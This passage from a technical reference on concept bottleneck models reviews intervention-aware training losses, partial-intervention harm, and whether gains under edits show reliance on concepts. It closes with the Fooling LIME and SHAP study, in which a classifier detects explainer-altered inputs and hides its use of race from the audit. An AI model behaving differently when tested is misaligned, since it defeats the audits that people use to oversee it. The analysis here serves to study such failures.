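| Validation improvement (fixed order) | Concepts whose correction helps most on validation images | 89.44 | 86.01 |
| Uncertainty | Concepts with predicted probabilities nearest 0.5 | 93.37 | 88.56 |
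| IntCEM's learned policy | Concepts favoured by ψ | 94.10 | – |
| CooP | Uncertain concepts that should change the predicted label | 94.68 | 89.09 |
| Skyline | The concept that most helps the true label | 99.76 | 95.25 |

IntCEM scores two to six points higher than the CEM under every policy, so its advantage does not depend on requesting concepts in the order it learned.

The learned policy is good but not exceptional. CooP, also from Chauhan and colleagues, adds the model's uncertainty about a concept to the expected change in the probability of the current label. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe their learned policy as equal to CooP or better. This is true on the MNIST tasks, but CooP is slightly ahead on CUB and leads by three points on CelebA with a quarter of the concepts correct. Asking about the most uncertain concept comes within one point of the learned policy on CUB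 and takes about the same time to compute.

The learned policy has a clearer advantage over CooP in speed. On CUB, CooP took about 1.6 times as long to choose a group. CooP also needs a search for suitable weights, which took up to 45 minutes. On CelebA, with only six concepts to consider, the learned policy was no faster.

The policy often requests concepts that a birdwatcher might find useful. For a fish crow that the model had misclassified as an American crow, it requested bill shape, wing shape, breast pattern, size and leg colour, in that order. Across CUB, it tended to request size and upperparts colour early, but the order differed a good deal between training runs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that several concepts may be about equally informative at a given point.

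Skyline, a policy that knows the label, shows how much better the choices could be. Chauhan and colleagues had already found a noticeable gap between it and the other policies in their experiments, and IntCEM training does not close it. But a policy that does not know the label cannot close the whole gap. On MNIST-Add, IntCEM's AUC under Skyline reaches 100.00 with half of the digits correct, then falls to 99.51 when all of them are. This happens because Skyline can use the label to pick the true values that favour the right answer first and leave those that count against it until last.

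This also affects one of the stronger claims for IntCEM, that correcting its concepts in random order can beat the theoretical best a CEM can achieve. The comparison is with a CEM corrected in Skyline's order, which is the best greedy order but not necessarily the best order overall. On CUB, the randomly corrected IntCEM is ahead when three-quarters of the concept groups are corrected (98.98% against 96.96%), but slightly behind when half are.

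### Training with random instead of learned requests

To find out what the learned policy contributes during training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a version of IntCEM without it, which draws the same kind of sequence but picks each further edit at random. At test time they corrected random groups in all the models, so the table compares how the models were trained, not how they choose requests. The table reports AUC for MNIST-Add and accuracy for the other tasks.

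| Task and share of groups corrected | CEM | IntCEM trained with random requests | IntCEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add, 25% | 91.66 | 93.81 | 93.78 |
| MNIST-Add, 100% | 96.68 | 99.47 | 99.51 |
| Complete CUB, 25% | 84.08 | 88.46 | 88.53 |
| Complete CUB, 100% | 96.75 | 99.85 | 99.90 |
| CelebA, 25% | 33.27 | 33.45 | 42.25 |
| CelebA, 100% | 48.10 | 53.39 | 70.02 |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that learning which concepts to request during training significantly improves test performance. The CelebA results support this, but on MNIST-Add and complete CUB, the versions trained with and without learned requests perform practically the same. Almost all of IntCEM's lead over the CEM on those two tasks must therefore come from other parts of the training.

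Several explanations remain possible. An IntCEM training step edits whole groups of concepts, as the tests do, while RandInt edits concepts one at a time. The IntCEM step also includes a second prediction, made with more of the concepts correct. In a separate experiment on CUB, accuracy rose more slowly with each correction when training sequences had only one further edit, or when the initial mask covered three-quarters of the groups. The number of further edits therefore seems to matter, but no experiment changed only the grouping.

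On CelebA the difference remains when all six concepts are correct and the order of requests no longer matters, so the policy must have changed what the model learned to put in its concept vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that a policy that targets wrong predictions concentrates training on those concepts' vectors, so the model learns better representations of the difficult concepts. If so, the improvement does not show up in the concept predictions on complete CUB, where IntCEM has a mean concept AUC of 92.51 and the CEM 94.46. They also suggest that IntCEM makes better use of leaked information, which stays in a vector after an edit.

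Some later work still selects concepts at random during training. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) divides concepts into sub-concepts and trains its models with RandInt. The intervention-aware procedure in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) corrects a random set of concepts several times for each example and averages the losses. The results above suggest that, on tasks like CUB, random selection works almost as well when the person at test time picks corrections without a learned policy.

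### Training cost

IntCEM took about 60% longer than the CEM per training epoch on CUB (64.9 seconds compared with 40.8). It also needed more epochs on average (224 compared with 174), which implies a total training time of about four hours, compared with two for the CEM. The number of epochs varied widely between runs, and some IntCEMs finished sooner than CEMs, so the difference per epoch is more reliable than the difference in total time.

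The extra time goes into the sequences of edits. Before each edit, Skyline compares the possible next corrections, which means running the label predictor many times. On CUB the label predictor is a single linear layer, so each run takes little compute, but a larger one would make this search slower. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the faster requests could make up for the extra time in a system that people correct often.

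Joint training also seems to give a better policy than adding one afterwards. A separate network, added to finished IntCEMs, learned to copy Skyline from 5,000 examples of its choices. With a quarter of the CUB groups correct, this policy reached 88.43%, no better than random requests. The comparison is not quite even, because joint training gives ψ an example of Skyline's choices at every step of every sequence, several million over a full run.

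### The same losses in scalar models

The three losses don't require concept vectors, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also added the rollout and prediction losses to joint CBMs and tested these on incomplete CUB. With sigmoid concepts, the new losses didn't improve accuracy at any number of edits and could lower it. With logit concepts, they raised accuracy above that of an ordinary joint CBM when many concepts were correct. But results varied widely between runs, especially after only a few edits, and accuracy with few or no edits was far below that of IntCEM.

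They give two reasons. A vector can carry information that the concept labels lack, which matters when the concept set is incomplete. Each edit to a scalar also blocks the task gradient, as in RandInt, so a sequence of edits blocks more of it with each step. They think this explains the unstable results.

The gradient argument probably does not fully explain the failure. In an independent CBM the task loss never reaches the encoder, yet on complete CUB this model reaches 98.97% with all concepts correct. The incomplete concept set may be the larger problem, since a scalar model has little left to learn from an edit once its concept values are correct. Training scalar models with the same losses on complete CUB would help separate the two explanations, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report results only on incomplete CUB.

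### How closely the tests match the training

IntCEM's high accuracy after edits comes from held-out photographs, so the model has not simply memorised its training images. In most other respects the tests closely resemble what the loss rewarded:

- **True values.** In both training and testing, a program reads each correction from the dataset's annotations. The main experiments have no uncertain or mistaken experts, and in a separate test with deliberately wrong edits accuracy fell sharply.
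- **The same concepts.** The tests correct the same 28 groups that the training corrects, and always a whole group at once.
- **The same kind of data.** Training and test photographs come from the same dataset and show the same 200 species.
- **Familiar request policies.** Random selection sets the initial mask in training, and the learned policy chooses the further edits. Both also appear in the tests.

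The model was not trained with the other policies in the tests, so its advantage under CooP or a fixed order is evidence that its response to interventions carries over to orders it was not trained on. This evidence is limited because each policy only picks a different subset of the same groups, and the random initial masks already expose the model to many subsets.

The number of corrected groups in training only partly matches the number in testing. On CUB, the first prediction in a training step has 7 groups corrected on average, the same as in the test at 25%. Six further edits bring the average to at most 13, just short of the 14 in the test at 50%. Training almost never reaches the 21 groups corrected at 75% or the 28 at 100%, yet test accuracy keeps rising at both levels. As with RandInt, the gap between training and testing is smaller than it seems if the model predicts most concepts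 well on its training images.

Espinosa Zarlenga describes IntCEM's loss terms as closer than RandInt's to the full-intervention loss L_int. How close depends on the number of concepts. On CelebA, six further edits can correct all six concepts, so some training steps include the fully corrected state. On CUB, the final prediction almost always comes from a partly corrected bottleneck, so the loss hardly ever penalises an error that remains when every concept is correct.

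## Penalties on the corrected state and on the path to it

Espinosa Zarlenga proposed the full-intervention loss L_int in 2026. It trains directly on the fully corrected state, which RandInt and IntCEM almost never reach on complete CUB, but it does not train on partly corrected states.

### One extra pass of the label predictor

With g̃(x, μ, c) again for the bottleneck after the edits in mask μ, and **1** for the mask that covers all k concepts, the loss is

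$$L_{int} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\big[L_Y\big(f(\tilde{g}(x,\mathbf{1},c)),\,y\big)\big].$$

Training adds it to the usual two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = L_Y(f(\hat{c}),y) + \lambda L_C + \lambda_{int} L_{int}.$$

As in IntCEM training, the encoder needs to run only once per image, so the only significant extra computation is a second run of the label predictor. When Espinosa Zarlenga added L_int to a CEM, total training time rose by about 10%.

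In the raven example, the model's own predictions give a task loss of 0.55. With all three true values, the score is 1 + 2 − 0 − 1 = 2, the probability of a raven is 88%, and the loss is 0.13. When λ_int = 5, the two task terms total about 1.2, with slightly more than half coming from the corrected state.

Every training step therefore includes both an ordinary prediction and a fully corrected one. RandInt almost never includes either on complete CUB, so it only approximates L_int.

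Espinosa Zarlenga describes independent training as the limit of L_int as λ_int grows without bound. For a sigmoid CBM, this description is exact for the label predictor, which in the limit learns only from true concepts. It is not quite exact for the encoder, because L_int sends no gradient through an overwritten scalar. So, unlike an independent CBM's encoder, this encoder still learns from the ordinary task loss however large λ_int becomes.

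### Benign leakage

L_int comes from an argument that some leakage is useful when the concept set is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it supplies the missing information without interfering with edits.

His definition splits each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a part C̄ᵢ that an edit changes and a residual part Rᵢ that it leaves alone. In a hybrid CBM, the concept units are the first part and the extra units are the second. Write R for all the residual parts together, and use the subscript −i for everything except concept i. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

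$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y;\bar{C}_i\mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

Suppose the concepts include wing colour but not bill shape. Sufficiency requires the residual part to contain whatever else the photograph shows about the species, including the bill. Localisation requires the wing-colour unit to add as much information about the species, given the rest of the bottleneck, as the true wing colour adds given the other true concepts. If the residual part also encoded wing colour, the wing-colour unit would add almost no information and localisation would fail.

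The link between L_int and sufficiency has a short proof. Assume that full correction turns the bottleneck into the pair (C, R), and that the label predictor is flexible enough to represent the true distribution of labels given that pair. The lowest cross-entropy it can reach is then the remaining uncertainty about the label,

$$H(Y\mid C,R) = H(Y\mid C) - I(Y;R\mid C).$$

Training cannot change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data. Lowering the loss therefore means raising I(Y; R | C), which cannot exceed I(Y; X | C) because the network computes R from the input X.

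The derivation above partly assumes localisation, for which there is no such proof. Espinosa Zarlenga instead relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. During a corrected pass, a known unit holds the true wing colour. A network that reads it there needs the extra units only for the remaining information, while a network that ignores it must predict wing colour and store a second copy elsewhere. He argues that training will favour the first solution when λ_int is large, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

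He also notes that the two conditions describe only the representation, while a model's response to edits also depends on its label predictor. A hybrid CBM could therefore satisfy both conditions and still respond badly. In his account, benign leakage makes an accurate and responsive label predictor possible but doesn't ensure that training finds one.

### Which models became responsive

Espinosa Zarlenga tested L_int on incomplete CUB with six kinds of model that had responded poorly to edits. Four were joint CBMs with sigmoid concepts, joint CBMs with logit concepts, hybrid CBMs with 500 extra units, and CEMs trained without RandInt. The other two were post-hoc CBMs, which compute concept scores from the features of an already trained network. One of these also had a residual path from those features to the label. All six responded better with L_int, often without losing ordinary or concept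 accuracy. Even a network trained with no concept loss became responsive.

Without interventions, the hybrid CBM with λ_int = 5 reached 73.31% accuracy and an independent CBM reached 47.61%, although both models predicted concepts almost equally well (mean AUCs of 93.65 and 93.90, respectively). After many corrections, the hybrid CBM also exceeded the accuracy that the independent CBM reached with every concept correct, so it must have combined the corrected values with information from its extra units.

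He chose λ_int from 0, 1, 5 and 10 using the area under the intervention curve on validation images, the same criterion used for λ_roll in IntCEM. He chose 5 for hybrid CBMs and CEMs and 10 for most of the other models.

The pattern held on four more tasks, mainly for models that keep their leaked information after an edit, such as hybrid CBMs and CEMs. One task used Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a set of animal photographs, with only 9 of its 85 attributes. On this task, joint sigmoid CBMs trained with L_int were at first more accurate than independent CBMs but lost accuracy with the first corrections. Editing a sigmoid unit destroys its leaked information, and L_int trains only the state in which every unit has lost it.

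A second group of experiments, with Espinosa Zarlenga among the authors, isolates the effect of the loss more clearly. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the logits of the concepts and of the extra units as draws from one joint Gaussian distribution. A correction then also updates the extra units. If μ_c and μ_r are the predicted means for the concepts and the extra units, and the Σ matrices hold their covariances, correcting all the concepts to logits z_c moves the mean of the extra units to

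$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z_c-\mu_c).$$

L_int is the task loss after this update. On incomplete CUB, models with 20 extra units responded to corrections with or without L_int. With 500 extra units and no L_int, label accuracy barely changed however many concepts Marcou and colleagues corrected. Adding L_int made the larger model respond about as strongly as the smaller one. Concept accuracy followed similar curves in all four cases, so the difference lay in how the label predictor used the concepts. For the smaller model, L_int also raised label accuracy without corrections on incomplete CUB, from 64.43% to 68.20%. On the other three tasks, the change was less than one point.

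### Fine-tuning an existing network

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, had already used loss after edits as a training objective, for networks that someone had trained without concepts. They define a model's intervenability as its expected drop in task loss when edited values c′ replace its predictions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(\hat{c}),y) - L_Y(f(c'),y)\big],$$

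where the choice of edits can follow any rule. L_int corresponds to the second term when the rule is to correct everything. A standard network has no concept units to overwrite, so they train a linear probe q on an internal activation z. An edit then searches for a new activation z′ that stays close to z but from which the probe reads the desired concepts. Fine-tuning minimises $(1-\beta)\,L_Y(f(z),y) + \beta\,L_Y(f(z'),y)$, where f is now the part of the network after z. Their experiments set β = 1, which drops the ordinary prediction from the loss, and update only f, so that the probe remains valid. On chest x-rays, the original networks did not improve under edits, while the fine-tuned ones did and overtook a CBM. Their AUC without edits also rose on one of the two x-ray datasets, from 0.789 to 0.808. Laguna and colleagues expected fine-tuning to "reinforce the model's reliance on the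 high-level attributes", but what their intervention curves measure is the response to edits.

### Harm from partial corrections

People rarely correct every concept. In the user studies of *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants made two or three corrections on average. These corrections often made the concept values more accurate, but the model's task accuracy improved in only one study, where laypeople worked with a deliberately inaccurate model.

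Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, ask whether L_int makes such partial corrections safe. Espinosa Zarlenga is again a co-author. Let ℓ_S be the task loss on one example after the concepts in a set S receive their true values, with any extra units held fixed. The intervention harm of correcting S is

$$\eta(S) = \mathbb{E}[\ell_S] - \mathbb{E}[\ell_\varnothing],$$

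where ∅ means no corrections. This is the measure of Laguna and colleagues with its sign reversed. A positive value means that correct information made the predictions worse on average. Verghese and colleagues call it endpoint harm when S contains every concept and partial harm when it does not.

Harm can be positive for some sets of concepts even if the usual intervention curve rises steadily. The curve averages over many randomly chosen sets, so gains from some can offset damage from others.

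### Why the two conditions do not prevent harm

Verghese and colleagues prove that an edit can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Their proof uses a model with one concept C and one relevant factor U that the annotations omit. Both are fair coin flips, and the label is Y = C + bU for some number b greater than 1. The model predicts the concept wrongly with probability p, so its prediction Ĉ usually equals C. Its single extra unit R is 0 if the predicted concept Ĉ equals U and 1 if they differ.

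The label predictor recovers U by comparing the concept unit with R, then computes its answer. Without an edit, this always gives the right U, because R and the comparison use the same Ĉ. Correcting the concept leaves R unchanged, so the comparison now gives the wrong U. The table shows one such case with b = 10, where the true concept is 1, the model has predicted 0 for it, and the omitted factor is 0.

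| | Concept unit | Extra unit R | Recovered U | Predicted label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the edit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

The edit fixes an error of 1 but creates an error of 10. In general, the expected squared error rises from p to b²p. Setting b = √(n + 1) makes the harm equal to np, where n can be arbitrarily large.

Localisation holds exactly, because R alone contains no information about Ĉ, so the concept unit adds one full bit about the label, just as the true concept does. Sufficiency nearly holds, because R and the true concept together give the right U except when the model has mispredicted the concept. With p = 0.01, R lacks only about 0.08 of the one bit it should contain. Yet with b = 10, the edit raises the expected squared error from 0.01 to 1.00.

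The result depends heavily on the scale of the label. An edit changes the prediction only in the 1% of cases where the concept was wrong, and the label was already wrong in those cases, so the share of exactly correct labels is 99% before and after the edit. Only the size of the remaining errors grows without limit. The model also has only one concept, so the harmful edit is a full correction, which L_int would penalise directly. The theorem shows that the two conditions are not enough, but evidence that L_int leaves partial corrections unsafe has to come from experiments.

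The construction does identify a cause that could also operate in real models. An extra unit can hold information that makes sense only alongside the model's original concept predictions, including their errors. The design of Marcou and colleagues, which updates the extra units after an edit, addresses this cause in principle. Their experiments do not test whether its Gaussian update would prevent this kind of harm.

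Even in a model with no extra units, a partial correction can give the label predictor unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the model predicts that a black bird's wing, back and tail are all brown. Correcting only the wing produces a black wing with a brown back and tail, a combination that may never occur in the training data.

### A penalty on each harmful step

Verghese and colleagues propose a monotonic loss, L_mono, that penalises any single correction that raises the task loss:

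$$L_{mono} = \mathbb{E}_{(S,i)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\big[\max(0,\;\ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S)\big].$$

Here S is the set of concepts already corrected and i is the next one. If the task loss for an image goes from 0.55 to 0.70 after one correction and to 0.40 after a second, the first step adds a penalty of 0.15 and the second adds none. L_int depends only on the final loss of 0.40. If no step raises the loss, no partly or fully corrected state can have a higher loss than the starting point.

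With 50 concepts there are about 28 quadrillion possible steps, so training samples a few. For each one, the program shuffles the concepts and draws a number from 0 to k − 1 with equal probability. It corrects that many concepts from the front of the order and takes the next one as i. Early and late corrections therefore appear equally often, unlike in RandInt, where most passes have about a quarter of the concepts corrected. Verghese and colleagues use five steps per batch of images because using more added little benefit in their synthetic tests.

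L_mono also applies a stop-gradient to the model's predicted concepts, treating them as fixed numbers, so the penalty can change the extra units and the label predictor but not the concept predictions. Without this restriction, the model could lower the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately. In the synthetic experiments, the stop-gradient largely prevented the rise in concept error that otherwise came with L_mono.

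A model that did not respond to edits would have an L_mono of zero, since no correction would raise its loss. L_mono penalizes corrections that raise the loss but does not reward those that lower it, which is one reason to combine it with L_int.

### Synthetic results

The synthetic task has five annotated concepts and 2 to 15 hidden ones that the model never sees. Verghese and colleagues trained 10,500 small hybrid CBMs, varying the weights of the two losses, the correlations among concepts, and how much the label depends on the hidden concepts. With only five annotated concepts, they could check all 32 possible sets of corrections and all 120 orders.

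Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. L_int brought endpoint harm below zero, so full correction helped on average, but partial harm remained. Adding L_mono to L_int reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone reduced endpoint harm less than L_int did. At moderate weights, ordinary accuracy differed by at most 0.043 percentage points from that of models trained without the two losses.

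Greater dependence on hidden concepts was associated with more endpoint harm and more harmful orders, but not with a larger maximum partial harm. Incompleteness therefore does not explain all the harm that can occur on the way to the corrected state.

### Eighty concept sets on CUB

For the test on photographs, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 attributes that CUB records for each image. The sets differed in how much they revealed about the species. On each set they trained three hybrid CBMs with 32 extra units and the same initial parameters: one without intervention losses, one with L_int, and one with both L_int and L_mono. All three used features from a fixed, pretrained image network. There were too many possible intervention orders to check them all, so they tested each model on the same 512 random orders, intervening on one concept at a time.

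L_int, which trains on the fully corrected state, reduced mean harm in that state from 0.0198 to −0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one harmful intermediate state. Adding L_mono cut this share to 51.4% and the mean of the largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Both percentages use a strict standard, under which a single harmful intermediate state makes an order unsafe.

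An order counts as harmful if the average test loss at any intermediate point exceeds its starting value by more than 0.00000001, which is a strict standard. The harms are small. A rise of 0.0054 in the loss lowers the typical probability of the correct species by about half a per cent of its value. The benefit of full correction under L_int is even smaller, at about a fifth of a per cent. These models hardly respond to edits, for better or worse, so their loss curves are almost flat and a slight fluctuation is enough to lift the loss above its starting value and make an order count as harmful.

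They also respond much less than the hybrid CBMs that Espinosa Zarlenga trained with L_int. The annotations are one likely reason. In his version of CUB, all photographs of a species share the same concept values, so a correction reveals a good deal about the species. The 312 attributes, by contrast, vary from image to image, and even with all 50 true values, a linear classifier still had 60% to 86% of its initial uncertainty about the species. Another possible reason is that Verghese and colleagues set λ_int to 1, while Espinosa Zarlenga selected 5 for hybrid CBMs. A larger weight might also have reduced partial harm on CUB, although in the synthetic experiments, where λ_int went as high as 1,000, it mainly affected endpoint harm.

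Correcting attributes one at a time probably creates more harmful states. If the model predicts that a black wing is red, correcting only "black wing" leaves the wing labeled both black and red. The earlier CUB experiments avoided this by correcting whole groups of mutually exclusive values at once. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate states may be implausible and suggest sampling more realistic ones in training.

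Ordinary accuracy barely changed, at 77.94% without the intervention losses, 78.21% with L_int and 78.11% with both. Concept predictions got worse, with a mean squared error of 0.1410 without the intervention losses, 0.1558 with L_int (about 10% higher) and 0.1461 with both. L_int cannot have caused this directly, since it sends no gradient to the concept units. It probably made the label predictor give the concept units more weight, so the ordinary task loss had more influence on their values. The increase is a reason to report concept error alongside any improvement under edits, since people need accurate concept predictions to decide what to correct.

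The evidence for L_mono is limited in a similar way to the evidence for L_int. The program trains on steps drawn from random orders, and the 512 test orders are random too. A birdwatcher would more likely begin with the concepts that look wrong or that a request policy suggests, and might stop after three. Verghese and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation and leave other policies to future work. Random orders rarely include such sequences. Even with random orders, as in L_mono's training, about half of the test orders still passed through a harmful state.

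## Why a high gain need not show reliance

RandInt, IntCEM, L_int and L_mono all train a model partly on states where the bottleneck contains true concept values. Intervention tests then measure accuracy in the same kind of state. A good result shows that the training worked, but when the model makes ordinary predictions, the bottleneck contains only values the model predicted itself.

Let h(x, v) be the label that a model gives image x when its concept values are v and the rest of the bottleneck comes from x as usual. The ordinary prediction is h(x, p̂), where p̂ holds the model's own estimates. The prediction after full correction is h(x, c), where c holds the true values. A model follows edits if h(x, c) is usually the right label. It relies on its concepts if h(x, v) changes when v moves between values that the model itself produces, for example when one photograph is given the estimates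 from another. Because these two properties depend on h at different inputs, a model can follow edits without relying on its concepts.

Koh and colleagues already described an edit as shifting the label predictor's inputs from one distribution to another. They used this to explain why their independent model did slightly worse than the others on knee x-rays without edits, but better once all ten findings were correct.

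Later work often infers how much a model relies on its concepts from how strongly it responds when those concepts are edited. For instance, *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model which bypasses its concepts should respond less to both correct and incorrect edits. By contrast, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, distinguish whether a user's corrections improve predictions, which interventions test, from how much of a model's accuracy its concept scores can explain.

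### Two models with one concept

The following example is this reference's own and does not come from a published experiment. Suppose a label is positive exactly when one concept is present. The model's estimate of the concept, p, is always 0.4 or 0.6, and it falls on the correct side of 0.5 for 90% of images. Each image also contains a shortcut r, such as a background that often accompanies the concept. The shortcut is +1 or −1 and has the correct sign for 80% of images.

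Model A predicts a positive label when p − 0.5 is positive. Its ordinary accuracy is 90%, and correcting the concept to 0 or 1 raises this to 100%, a gain of 10 points.

Model B predicts a positive label when r + 4(p − 0.5) is positive. The table shows its score in every case.

| Shortcut | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | Edited to 0 | Edited to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = +1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | −1 | 3 |
| r = −1 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −3 | 1 |

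The score's sign always matches r in the two ordinary columns, because the estimate can move the score by only 0.4 in either direction. An edit moves the score by 2, so the sign always matches the edit in the two edited columns. Model B's accuracy therefore rises from 80% to 100%. This 20-point gain is twice Model A's, although the concept estimate never decides Model B's ordinary label.

The estimate does affect Model B's confidence. If the score passes through a sigmoid and r is +1, changing p from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers the probability of a positive label from 80% to 65%. Model B thus relies on the concept for its probabilities but not for its labels, and intervention curves usually show only label accuracy.

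Incorrect edits do not distinguish the models either, since setting the concept to the wrong value brings both down to 0%. Model A loses more points than Model B only because it started higher.

The result would change if the estimates were confident, such as 0.02 and 0.98. With a weight of 4, the concept outweighs the shortcut whenever p is below 0.25 or above 0.75, so Model B would follow the concept in ordinary predictions too, and both models would go from 90% to 100%.

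The example also depends on an underconfident estimate. An estimate that is right 90% of the time should be 0.1 or 0.9, and at those values Model B's label would follow it. If 0.4 and 0.6 were calibrated probabilities, the estimate would be right only 60% of the time, and Model A would gain 40 points and Model B 20. Which model gains more depends on these choices, but Model B still gains 20 points even though the estimate never determines an ordinary label.

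Concept training pushes estimates towards 0 and 1, so a real model probably has many confident estimates and some uncertain ones. A shortcut has the most influence where the estimates are uncertain, and even a correct edit changes the bottleneck a lot in those cases.

### What an edit cannot change in a concept vector

A CEM can behave like Model B because part of each concept vector is out of reach of edits. The derivation is again this reference's own, and it starts from the mixing formula of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. For concept i, let mᵢ be the mean of the "present" and "absent" vectors and dᵢ their difference:

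$$m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{c}_i^{+} + \hat{c}_i^{-}), \qquad d_i = \hat{c}_i^{+} - \hat{c}_i^{-}.$$

The mixture is then

$$\hat{c}_i = m_i + (\hat{p}_i - \tfrac{1}{2})\,d_i.$$

In the earlier raven example, "large bill" had the vectors (2, 1) and (0, −1) and a probability of 0.3. Their mean is (1, 0) and their difference is (2, 2), so the mixture is (1, 0) − 0.2 × (2, 2) = (0.6, −0.4), as before. Editing the probability to 1 changes the −0.2 to 0.5 but leaves the mean the same, so the mixture becomes (2, 1).

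With a linear label predictor, the score for species y is

$$s_y = b_y + \sum_i w_{y,i}\cdot m_i + \sum_i (\hat{p}_i - \tfrac{1}{2})\; w_{y,i}\cdot d_i,$$

where b_y is a constant and w_{y,i} holds the weights that species y gives to concept i's vector. Edits change only the second sum. The first sum is the score that the photograph would get if every concept had a probability of one half. The network computes the mean vectors from the photograph, so they can contain information about the species that no correction removes. On complete CUB they hold 1,792 numbers, and they work much like the extra units of a hybrid CBM.

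A model can have a large first sum and still use its concepts. Using one half as the neutral probability is a convention, and another choice would move part of the second sum into the first. Reliance depends on whether the second sum can change the label when the probabilities take their ordinary values.

Model B is a CEM with one concept. The first number is r + 2 in the "present" vector and r − 2 in the "absent" vector. Their mean is r and their difference is 4, so the score is r + 4(p − 0.5). The CEM can compute p from a second number in each vector, which has zero weight in the label predictor.

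None of the intervention-aware losses requires the first sum to be small. They reward correct labels after edits, and label information in either sum helps produce them. In the example, removing the shortcut while keeping the concept weight at 4 would raise L_int from 0.10 to 0.13. The same change would also raise the ordinary task loss from 0.41 to 0.55 if the errors of the shortcut and the estimate are independent.

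When the concept set is incomplete, a useful first sum is part of the purpose, because the model has to get the missing information from somewhere. Koh and colleagues suggested supplying it through a direct path from the input to the label, with a constraint such as an adversarial loss to keep that path from using the annotated concepts. RandInt, IntCEM and L_int include no such constraint.

The mean vectors also make confident estimates less reassuring than they were in the two-model example, because the vectors' influence can vary between photographs. Suppose a CEM recognises 80 of 100 birds directly, and its first sum favours the right label by 5 on those photographs. On the other 20, the first sum is zero. The concept estimates are all close to 0 or 1, so they contribute about 2 for or against the right label, and half of them are wrong on those 20 photographs. Ordinary accuracy is 90%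 and edited accuracy is 100%, as for Model A, but no concept value could change the label on 80% of the photographs.

A gain in accuracy comes only from photographs that the model got wrong before its concept values were corrected. On complete CUB, IntCEM classifies about 4,500 of the 5,794 test photographs correctly before any correction, and nearly all of these stay correct afterwards, so the gain gives little evidence about how the model reached those labels. It is better evidence about the other photographs. If a model had confident but wrong concept values and correcting them fixed the label, the wrong label depended on those values.

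### How shared weights connect edits to ordinary predictions

There is good reason to think that training a model to follow edits should also make it rely more on its concepts, because the model uses the same weights for edited and ordinary passes. In a linear label predictor, a concept with weight b and value p contributes b(p − 0.5) to the score, whether p is an estimate or an edit. An estimate of 0.9 has 80% of the effect of an edit to 1, and an estimate of 0.98 has 96%. Raising b to make edits more effective therefore increases the influence of ordinary estimates in the same proportion.

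In the example, this can make Model B rely on its concept. In the table, the weight on the shortcut stays at 1 while the weight on the concept varies.

| Concept weight | Ordinary label follows | No edits | Edited | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shortcut | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 4 (Model B) | Shortcut | 80% | 100% | 20 |
| 12 | Concept estimate | 90% | 100% | 10 |

Training would favour the last row over Model B, because raising the weight from 4 to 12 lowers L_int from 0.10 to about 0.002 and the ordinary task loss from 0.41 to 0.29. Intervention-aware training could therefore increase reliance while making the gain smaller, which is another reason not to treat the size of the gain as a measure of reliance.

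The argument is weaker when the shortcut is more accurate than the concept estimate. Suppose r is right 95% of the time and p is still right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The weights that minimise the ordinary loss give the shortcut a contribution of 2.94 and the estimate a contribution of 2.20, so the predicted label always follows the shortcut. An edit contributes about 11, so it always outweighs the shortcut. L_int is therefore already close to zero at these weights, and training on it barely changes them. Editing the concept raises accuracy from 95% to 100%, although the concept estimate again never decides the label when there is no edit.

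Such shortcuts are realistic on CUB, where the standard network of Koh and colleagues was more accurate than any of their concept models.

Espinosa Zarlenga provides some evidence that L_int does change weights that ordinary predictions use. On incomplete CUB, he listed the five bottleneck units with the largest weights for each species and compared the lists of different models. Although the hybrid CBM had 522 units and the independent CBM had only 22, they shared an average of 4.31 of the five when the hybrid model was trained with L_int. Without L_int, they shared only 2.01. Two independent CBMs with different random seeds shared 4.45.

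This is a large change in the expected direction, and a linear label predictor uses the same weights in every pass. But the five largest weights do not show how much the remaining units contribute together. If each of the 500 extra units had a tenth of the weight of a concept, they could outweigh five concepts when they all shifted the prediction in the same direction. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its unit. Doubling a unit's values and halving its weight leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the unit's rank by weight.

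### A classifier that recognised the test

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a system to behave one way on ordinary inputs and another way under test. The tests were LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining a single prediction. They change features of an input and measure how the output responds, much as a concept edit changes the bottleneck. The altered inputs often look quite different from real data.

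Slack and colleagues used this difference. In one experiment, on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, they trained a random forest, a standard type of classifier, to tell real records from altered ones. The combined system predicted the risk of reoffending from race alone when a record was real, and from an invented feature unrelated to race when it was altered.

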